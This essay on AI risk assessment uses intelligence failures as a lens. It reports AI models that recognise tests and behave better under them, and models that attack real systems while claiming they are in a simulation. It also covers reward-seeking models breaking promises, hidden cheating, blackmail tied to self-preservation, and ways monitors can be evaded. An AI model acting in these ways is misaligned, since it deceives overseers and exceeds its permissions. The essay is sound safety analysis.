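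Kuran uses an imagined society of ten people to show how one person's change of mind can turn a lone protest into a revolution. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests whatever the others do, so 10 per cent of the population is protesting. Nobody else joins, because the next lowest threshold is 20. Now suppose that a private grievance lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10. The second person joins, which makes 20 per cent and brings in the third. That brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

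If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same change of mind would have led to only two protesters. Before that change, the two societies look identical from the outside, with one person protesting and nine at home. A spy among the opposition would not help much, because the opposition doesn't know other people's thresholds either.

Kuran cites a poll, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, that asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes but not so fast, and 76 per cent said it had surprised them completely. If hindsight bias affected these answers, even fewer had really expected it. Kuran also notes that after a revolution, people have good reason to exaggerate how much they had always hated the old government. Investigators therefore find plenty of evidence of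 discontent that was not available to anyone beforehand.

Jervis adds that rulers who saw a revolution coming would flee, make concessions or use force, so a revolution that succeeds has usually surprised the people with the most at stake. Even Khomeini misjudged some of what happened in Iran.

The model is hard to test because nobody can measure people's thresholds in advance. But if it is roughly right, the failure to foresee the Shah's fall is not in itself evidence that the CIA was badly organised. An inquiry that assumes otherwise will still find organisational causes, because every organisation has faults. The model doesn't excuse the analysts for repeating the same forecast of a crackdown as the protests grew, because they could have noticed that without knowing anyone's threshold. Nor does it excuse the CIA's failure to foresee 9/11, because that attack was planned and some people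 knew the plan.

### How studying a model differs from studying a government

Unlike intelligence analysts, AI risk assessors can run experiments. Nobody could rerun August 1978 with a different Iranian prime minister to see whether the moderate clerics would settle, but assessors can give a model the same task a thousand times, change one detail and see what happens. They can also deliberately train a flaw into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know about the flaw can find it. If they do this with enough models, some flawed and some not, they can count misses and false alarms, which intelligence agencies have rarely been able to do.

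Experiments should make it easier to test a belief before a crisis. But they are less informative if the model detects that it is being tested, because this recognition, called evaluation awareness, can change how it behaves. An assessor who treats every clean test result as proof of safety is reasoning rather like the analysts who were reassured by the Shah's restraint. Treating every clean result as proof of concealment would repeat the mistake on Iraq. To avoid both errors, assessors need to decide beforehand which results would change their minds.

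Some questions also concern the whole field of AI rather than a single model. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, depends partly on how fast AI would have progressed without much help from AI, and no one can rerun the field's history to find out.

Assessors can also look inside a model, since the company has a complete copy of it, but researchers understand only some of what happens there. Many models write out reasoning before they answer. Assessors can read this reasoning, but it may not be a full or honest account of why a model acts as it does. The British had a similar problem in North Africa in the Second World War. They were decoding messages from Erwin Rommel, the German commander, to his superiors, and were misled because Rommel was exaggerating his shortages to get more supplies.

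Other differences make the assessors' job harder. The company builds the thing it assesses, so the assessors' findings can change it. If a test reveals bad behaviour, the company can train the model until it passes. That may remove the fault, or only stop it from showing up in that test. The company also makes money from its models, which gives it a more direct stake in the findings than the CIA had in Iran. The CIA's reasons to want the Shah to survive included the listening posts there.

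AI companies also have no past catastrophe to learn from. The figure of 1 in 100 in the calculation about regimes was invented, but a historian could get a real one by counting. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, so nobody can say what share of warnings about them would be right. It is equally hard to interpret warnings not coming true. But a reviewer who reads a company's risk report today at least can't be influenced by knowing how things turned out.

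### Is NASA a better comparison?

AI companies assess systems they build themselves, so they may learn more from engineering organisations than from intelligence services. NASA and its contractors, for example, designed the space shuttle, decided whether it was safe to fly, and had a launch schedule to keep.

Jervis calls the official inquiry into the Challenger accident superficial, which seems harsh given its work on the seals and temperature. He thinks the best part was the independent analysis by one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

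In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan drew on about a decade of work on the case to argue that the managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Engineers were worried when they first found damage to the seals, because the design did not allow for any. But the shuttle had come back safely, so they studied the damage and decided that this much was acceptable. When a later flight came back with worse damage, they repeated the process and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". It resembles the reasoning about the Shah, in which each larger protest raised the level of unrest that would count as serious. The same could happen at an AI company if its models keep doing things the company once said would be alarming, and nothing terrible follows.

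Vaughan's study has the usual weakness of starting from a failure, since NASA had flown 24 earlier missions with the same habits and all of them had returned safely. Her account became more convincing in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry. A piece of foam had hit its wing during launch, and foam strikes were another kind of damage NASA had got used to.

NASA is probably the better guide to how a company might come to tolerate a known fault. It is less useful for thinking about a model with a hidden aim, because such a model, unlike a rubber seal, could detect that engineers are testing it.

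### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from an intelligence failure applies to AI companies only if it meets three conditions. One is that the supposed cause made a difference to the failure. The popular story that the Shah's secret police misled the CIA doesn't meet this condition, because the police told the CIA so little. Overwork before 9/11 meets it only partly, because the CIA's bin Laden unit sent the FBI other reports in the same busy weeks.

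For a lesson to carry over, the mechanism behind the failure must also be able to operate in a company. A warning copied to 50 people can go unanswered in any organisation, but AI companies have no equivalent of the legal "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations.

Finally, there must be evidence that the mechanism operates in AI companies. A company's resemblance to the CIA is a reason to look for this evidence, but can't replace it. The main sources are the companies' risk reports, outside reviews and accounts of incidents. The companies write much of this material themselves and redact parts of it, so an outsider who finds no sign of a problem has to ask, as the Iraq analysts should have, whether a sign would be visible if the problem existed. A lack of complaints about withheld information is some evidence that there is no such problem if reviewers have interviewed the company's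 staff freely, but very little if they have read only what the company chose to give them.

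## Do AI risk assessors rely on beliefs that only a crisis could disprove?

Anthropic's assessors rely on one such belief, that the company's models are unlikely to be able to misbehave in secret. They treat it more carefully than the CIA treated its belief that the Shah would crack down. If the belief is true, a long search that turns up nothing alarming is good news. But the search could also turn up nothing if a model were able to hide its misbehavior, and the company might then find out only after the model had done serious harm.

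### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic starts from eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general or sabotage particular projects. It could help later models misbehave by leaving backdoors in code or poisoning their training data. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. The company argues in Claim 7 that this list is good enough, and in Claim 8 that the risk from deliberately engineered flaws is low.

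That leaves misalignment that emerges by accident, which Anthropic divides into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists, because it has seen examples. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, affecting what a model does in a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is the product of three factors:

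risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic rates the factors in words, roughly as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Would anyone prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
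| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

The formula is true by definition, as thezvi points out, and nobody knows how to measure its factors, so only the claims can make the argument persuasive. thezvi also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, since it might appear only when the model assigns a low probability to being tested.

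### The claim that supports the others

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. It is not in the table because it isn't about any one factor. In its February report, Anthropic began the corresponding argument with its prior expectations, based on experience with earlier models and training incentives. By August it had put secrecy first, which makes it easier to see how much depends on secrecy.

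Claim 3, for example, depends partly on experience. Anthropic found no severe, pervasive misalignment in its earlier models and trained the new ones in similar ways, so the new ones probably have none either. This reasoning holds only if the company would have noticed such misalignment in the earlier models. The same is true of its alignment assessment, the tests and reviews in which it looks for bad behaviour before release.

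Anthropic supports Claim 5 by arguing that a model set on causing harm would probably have to try several times. Many of these attempts would happen where the company has monitors, which would catch at least one, and the company would then act. If the monitors catch any given attempt a quarter of the time and a model makes ten attempts, the chance that they miss all ten is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6 per cent, so even a fairly poor monitor looks adequate.

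But this calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of being caught, regardless of the others. A model that could tell which of its work the monitors covered could make all ten attempts elsewhere, and they would probably all go undetected. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. The monitors also produce so many false alarms that the company runs a second filter on the results before its staff review about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, the filter cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems.

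Claim 6 is the hardest to accept if Claim 1 is false. thezvi rejects it, arguing that if Anthropic had not noticed pervasive misalignment, it probably would not have prevented the harm either. Anthropic says only that prevention is "somewhat likely", but even that is generous if its understanding of the model has turned out to be badly wrong.

Part of the argument would hold even if Claim 1 were false. Under Claim 4, Anthropic argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe along any of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. That could be true even of a model that was good at hiding. But Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims fail if Claim 1 is false.

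### How far the comparison with Iran goes

An assessor confident that models can't hide anything can take a lack of visible misbehaviour as a sign that there is none, much as the Shah's restraint reassured the analysts on Iran. Either belief could be false for a long time without anyone seeing evidence against it.

The comparison fails in an important respect, because Anthropic can test Claim 1 by experiment. Its staff can ask a model to solve a problem without writing down its reasoning, to keep something out of the reasoning it does write, to disguise what it is doing, or to misbehave only on selected occasions. So far, models have been bad at all of these. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for the model Mythos Preview (April 2026) already covered secret keeping and reasoning that outsiders can't read. If a later model did well on such tests, the results would cast doubt on Claim 1 before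 any disaster had happened.

Anthropic also lists four ways its argument could be wrong: the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The CIA's analysts gave their readers no such warning about the crackdown.

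A model that was very good at acting covertly could deliberately score low on a test of that ability, so the tests are most reliable for models that still have little of it. If the ability grows gradually, Anthropic should see scores rise before any model is good enough to fake a low one. If it appears suddenly, which is one of the company's own four worries, the tests may miss it. thezvi is unimpressed by the evidence for Claim 1 for a similar reason, but thinks the claim is probably true for now and will become less so.

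### What a passed test is worth

The more often a dangerous model would pass a test, the less reassuring it is when a model passes. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that 5 per cent of models are dangerous and that a safe model passes an alignment test 95 per cent of the time. Out of 2,000 models, 100 would be dangerous and 1,900 safe, and 1,805 of the safe ones would pass.

If dangerous models pass 20 per cent of the time, 20 of the 100 dangerous models pass, along with 1,805 safe ones. A model that has passed then has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous (20 in 1,825), so the test has been very useful. But if dangerous models can recognise the test and pass 90 per cent of the time, 90 of them pass, and the chance is 4.7 per cent (90 in 1,895). The company would then have learned almost nothing from a pass, although the result would look the same in both cases.

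Failing a test is also weaker evidence that a model is dangerous if dangerous models can recognise the test. When they can't, 80 dangerous models and 95 safe ones fail, so nearly half of the models that fail are dangerous. When they can, only 10 of the 105 that fail are dangerous.

Running more tests helps only if they fail to catch dangerous models for different reasons. If the 20 per cent figure applied to two tests, and passing one did not affect the chance of passing the other, a model that passed both would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. But a model that passed the first because it recognised the test would probably recognise the second as well. Passing many such tests may then provide little more evidence of safety than passing one.

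Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its alignment assessment. thezvi replies that it would undermine the assessment much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. This is the right objection, because the assessment's value depends on how often a dangerous model would pass it, and researchers can't learn that from the behaviour of safe models. Anthropic has some evidence from models it deliberately trained to be misaligned, whose bad behaviour would have been easy to detect. But a model that became misaligned by accident might be subtler than the ones researchers know how to make.

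### Models that recognise tests

An Anthropic experiment shows how a model can have a fault and still pass a test for it. The company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, including cheating. According to the August report, as quoted by thezvi, the model cheated significantly less on a set of coding problems when testers presented them as a test for cheating. Its reasoning often included the explanation that it was holding back because the test called for that. Presenting the problems this way made no significant difference to the model before the training.

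The experiment shows that training can produce a model whose behaviour in a test it recognises is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. It is no evidence that current models secretly recognise tests and hide their aims, because the testers told this model what the test was for and it wrote its reasons where they could read them.

Evaluation awareness also appears to be increasing in the models that companies release. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Many of Anthropic's arguments for Claim 1 concern what a model can keep out of its written reasoning, so OpenAI's result is relevant to beliefs of this kind, even though it concerns another company's model.

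METR (2026) warned in March, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, later both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, which had tried to plant malicious code during one of AISI's tests. But by the autumn they disagreed on whether the newer models were better trained or just more aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations fit the test results, but they predict opposite behaviour when nobody is testing the models.

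Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the same problem about training. Companies report how their models do on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the tests. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

A model can also believe it is in a test when it isn't. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar quotes the company's account of its model Mythos 5. The model worked out that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This belief made it behave worse. So assessors can't assume that a model always looks safer than it is when it thinks it is being tested. A model that behaves badly in tests it takes for simulations may be more careful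 elsewhere.

### Safe because the models are not capable enough

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but for a different reason. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

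Limited capability is a sounder reason for calling the risk low than a clean alignment test, because it doesn't require anyone to know what a model is aiming at. But it will stop holding sooner, as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already noted that misaligned reasoning might go unseen in the tests, and had judged the risk low partly because of the models' limited capabilities. A year later the reason was much the same, but the models were far more capable. As far as anyone can tell, both judgments were right. But analysts also repeated their forecast of a crackdown in Iran as the protests grew, and somebody needs to keep track of how much capability still counts as limited.

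METR's reviews of a different section of Anthropic's reports, on automated research, show how that can weaken. According to METR, Anthropic argued in February that the overall risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to measure further gains, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

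In its review in May, METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. That was only one answer in 16, but it mattered more than usual because the argument depended mostly on the survey. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it automated research completely.

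METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the February report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating research in a key field. The lack of reports is informative because many people were using the model and somebody would probably have noticed. The same argument would not work for Model 2, which only Anthropic uses.

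By August the standard had changed. Anthropic now argued that its models could not replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers, and some of its engineers thought models might replace junior employees within several months, as thezvi reports. The new standard is closer to the danger Anthropic has in mind, so the change may be justified. But the company could once cite its models' inability to replace entry-level researchers as evidence that the danger was a long way off, and it may soon lose that evidence without having crossed any threshold.

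### A warning line that is hard to see

The threshold for automated research is supposed to give an early warning. Anthropic sets it at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The danger Anthropic worries about most is a runaway process that would multiply the effective scale of AI training by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. A company that noticed the doubling might still have time to act.

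But in November METR thought it plausible that July's models had already crossed the line. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Its central estimate in the private version was a speedup factor of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

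The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so it makes little sense to treat one as safe and the other as a warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also significantly uncertain about it. METR and Anthropic still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But if a company can pass its early warning line without knowing it, it will get less warning than it planned for.

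### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic has changed its assessment of misalignment risk without a catastrophe forcing it to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. By August 2026 the company rated it "low", which is a higher level of risk on this scale.

The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating out of caution, citing recent cybersecurity incidents and its own greater uncertainty. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also made it less confident in the part of Claim 3 that relies on experiments with deliberately misaligned models. In those experiments, serious misalignment had seemed hard to produce by accident.

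thezvi found it strange that Anthropic still defended "very low" at all. Under Claim 8 the company rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. thezvi would have leaned towards "medium", but also notes that nobody has strictly defined the words, so the choice is partly a matter of feel. Without definitions, it is hard to say how much worse things would have to get before the rating changed again.

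The rating also came before Anthropic had reviewed some of the evidence. AISI had published its report on Mythos 5 on 4 August, but Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its own report. It reviewed them in October, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which covers unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 test runs. Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, therefore did not fully account for one of the most serious known cases.

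### What would show the belief to be wrong in time

Waiting for a model to misbehave is a poor way to test Claim 1. thezvi expects that models clever enough to see the risks of a misaligned plan will avoid it until it looks likely to work, which could be long after they become able to carry it out. Their behaviour might then change suddenly. Tests of what models can do could give earlier warning, if the models do their best on them.

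It would help to decide in advance which scores would be too high. Anthropic could state, for example, how long a piece of reasoning a model would have to do unseen before the company withdrew Claim 1 and every claim that depends on it. Anthropic also says it would invest in stronger protections against backdoors in code if necessary, and thezvi similarly asks what would make them necessary and what the company would then do.

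The company could also measure how often its searches miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but had left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

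The second search is much better evidence than the first, partly because it found all four cases Anthropic already knew about. But four is a small sample, and the models in these cases had been told they were in a simulation, so they had little reason to hide anything. Planting many more examples, including some written to look innocent, would give a more useful estimate of how often such a search misses a model that is trying to hide.

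METR recommended in May that Anthropic report more leading indicators of automated research, and the August report contains a promising one. CoBench measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Anthropic has named that figure before any model has reached it, which the analysts on Iran failed to do for the level of unrest.

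One such figure is not enough, since indicators can disagree. On a general index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress, while its jump on CoBench looks much larger. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. If that continues, the belief that the models are not capable enough will also become hard to disprove before a crisis.

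## Do assessors assume that a model reasons as they do?

Assessors sometimes assume that a model reasons as they do, and Anthropic has admitted to one case. In July 2026 it said that its models had attacked real companies during security tests because the models believed they were in a simulation. Its main evidence was that the models had written this in their reasoning. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements.

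Assessors have to consider a model's motives, because they can't tell what it will try to do just from what it can do. The easiest way to guess is to ask what they would do in its place. Relying on that guess without checking it is called mirror-imaging. It often occurs alongside anchoring, which is sticking too closely to a first view as new evidence comes in, and groupthink, in which members of a group keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. But it is a separate error, since an analyst working alone on a new problem can mirror-image without doing either.

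Anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to something that isn't human, is broader than mirror-imaging. An assessor who imagines a model as a film villain is anthropomorphising it, but usually isn't assuming that it reasons as the assessor does. A second reviewer may correct groupthink, but one who shares the first reviewer's assumptions about how any sensible agent behaves will probably repeat the mirror-imaging. An intelligence service can hire people who have lived in the country they study, but an AI company has no equivalent option.

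### The missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union was sending large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. On 19 September, the US intelligence agencies judged in an estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), that the main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's communist government. The analysts thought the Soviets were unlikely to install medium-range nuclear missiles, because doing so would break with Soviet practice and the Soviets "evidently" recognised that an offensive base might provoke the United States to intervene. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed missile sites on the island.

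Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He admitted that the conclusion was wrong but denied that the analysts had misread the evidence. The CIA's inspector general had reviewed the reports from Cuba and found eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought that at most two or three of them should have "stopped the clock", and none had arrived before the analysts finished.

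Kent also argued that the Soviets had made the mistake. His analysts had expected a missile base to provoke a strong American reaction, and it did. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then backed down. Kent concluded that, in a way, the analysts' misjudgment of Soviet intentions "got an ex post facto validation".

But the crisis confirmed only that Kent's analysts understood Americans. To predict what Khrushchev would do, they also needed to know whether he understood Americans, and they had assumed he did. In *The Perils of Analysis*, Smith (2007) found no sign in Kent's article that anyone had tested this assumption. He describes the leader the analysts had in mind as a "Russian-speaking Western rational actor".

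Kent speculated that Khrushchev had thought American resolve was weakening, but Smith, citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says Khrushchev considered the United States aggressive and feared it would invade Cuba. Khrushchev expected working missiles to deter an invasion, whereas the analysts expected them to provoke one. His plan was a bad gamble, but it followed from a view the analysts had not considered.

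The charge of mirror-imaging would have insulted Kent. He called seeing the world through the other man's eyes the first rule of the job, and compared critics who recommended it to people telling pastry cooks about wheat flour. Yet he didn't notice that he had broken the rule. He has a partial defence, because the analysts also relied on the Soviets' record of caution in earlier crises, which was evidence about the Soviets even if it turned out to be a poor guide.

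John McCone, the CIA's director, had expected the missiles. The State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20* includes a comment on the estimate, arguing that a Cuban base would give the Soviets a valuable bargaining position, so they "might take an unexpected risk" to get one. This argument rightly starts from what the base was worth to Moscow. But one correct forecast doesn't show that McCone had a better method, and Smith mentions a scholarly study that found no general lesson in it.

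### Means, motive and opportunity

A threat model has to include some idea of why a model would do harm. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR sorted the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March 2026 could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

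On means, METR found that the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On motive, METR plotted known incidents by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its bounds and how much it had done to avoid detection. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to finish them, but METR knew of none that, outside artificial scenarios, had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

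On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

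The conclusion depends partly on what the companies chose to share. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could redact its own information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

The scheme comes from crimes committed by people, but METR has defined motive loosely enough to avoid most of the danger. It asks whether agents might attempt harmful actions, which an agent can do without wanting anything in the way a burglar wants money. The greater risk is that the scheme leads assessors to look, as a detective would, for a culprit with a purpose of its own. A rogue deployment is the sort of thing such a culprit would start. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models broke into other people's systems while pursuing no goal beyond the exercise that the company had set them.

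A detective also expects a motive to last. Anthropic replayed one of these incidents with its model Mythos 5 and inserted a reminder of which systems were in bounds. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55 per cent if it had taken one turn since, and 40 per cent after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. It is hard to say what the model's motive was if a few turns of its own work could change how often it stopped by so much.

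METR also had one of its researchers spend several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. Kent dismissed exercises of this kind. He described an intelligence service whose imitation Kremlin staff, which included former Communists, produced flawless Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered. METR's exercise was safer because it tested what the monitors would miss and did not try to predict what a model would want. The researcher got past the monitors with modest effort. But METR noted that the researcher could plan in private notes, while a model has to do much of its planning in written reasoning that the company can read. Monitors that covered the notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

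### Taking a model at its word

Assessors may treat a model's written reasoning as an honest account of its motives because it reads like a person thinking aloud. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" the systems it attacked were part of the simulation. The company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was describing them partly as "motivated reasoning".

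Anthropic then compared what Mythos 5 had written with what it could recognise. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged that 79 per cent of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written this alongside only 1 per cent of its actions. The model also admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13 per cent otherwise.

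Another Anthropic model, built for internal research, had also attacked a real company. Researchers asked it 300 times whether it would carry on if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no 225 times, but in 210 of those cases it carried on, usually after narrowing its plan or arguing that the target was simulated.

Other experiments found gaps between what models write and what they do. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to cheat in training gave a friendly, reassuring answer when researchers asked about its goals. According to the headline, it was hiding dangerous intent 70 per cent of the time. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training. The models mentioned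 their grader, the automated process that scores their work, in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to suit it in 39 to 42 per cent, so in some transcripts they must have acted to suit it without mentioning it.

A safeguard can fail if it relies on a model's written reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent.

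Assessors shouldn't ignore a model's reasoning either. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model noticed the harm it was doing and wrote this down. METR also found that the most advanced models depended on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a model planning something difficult would probably leave traces in its reasoning. Those traces are good evidence of what a model is working on, but much weaker evidence of why it is doing it.

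### A motive without a good human parallel

Companies and researchers often explain a model's misbehaviour in terms that would also fit an office worker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the "persistence" of a model built for long tasks gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Anthropic describes a motivated reasoner, a model that talks itself into things. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that seek "apparent success", as a colleague might by making poor work look finished.

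These descriptions fit the behaviour, but they don't all explain it. Redwood goes beyond the comparison to suggest that the behaviour arises because training rewards the wrong things when tasks are hard to check. "Persistence" doesn't specify the model's aim, which might be to finish the job for the user or to get a good score from whatever is grading it. In training, both aims usually lead to the same behaviour.

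Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader by writing thousands of fake memos, articles and papers and training two copies of the model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

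| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any fake documents, so it had not learned to lie from them. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An assessor who saw only the 9 per cent figure could easily have concluded that the model cared about keeping promises.

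Højmark and colleagues tested whether a grader's preferences affected trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over 14 sets of coding tests, those preferences influenced the model's choices more as training progressed. The results changed comparatively little when the researchers instead set users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another. This suggests that later versions were not simply taking more notice of whatever they read.

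The evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the fake documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. But the method did well on models whose aims the researchers knew. In one test, a model that Redwood had trained to cheat on coding tasks favoured the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

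The nearest human parallel is a student who writes whatever the examiner wants. But a student wants the marks for something, such as a degree, and stops caring about the examiner once the course is over. Højmark and colleagues could not tell whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In one transcript, which they picked as a striking example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model had seen a note suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones, and it tried to satisfy the grader rather than the user. Few assessors would predict that by imagining themselves helping the user.

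### Telling a useful analogy from a projected one

Comparisons with humans often work because developers train models on an enormous amount of human writing, and it would be odd if nothing of how people reason had carried over. People who have put hours into a plan tend to explain away signs that it is a mistake. Mythos 5 did something similar and, like many people, was more candid in private. Ruling out all such comparisons assumes that models are nothing like us, and that assumption needs evidence too.

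It would also leave assessors with little to base an estimate on except the worst a model could do. Kent warned against worst-case estimates because readers either stop listening or get frightened and make a bad decision.

But models learn about invented characters as well as ordinary people from human writing. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced blackmail by Claude in part to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. If that's right, Claude was behaving like one of those characters, and an assessor who asked "What would I do?" would have missed it.

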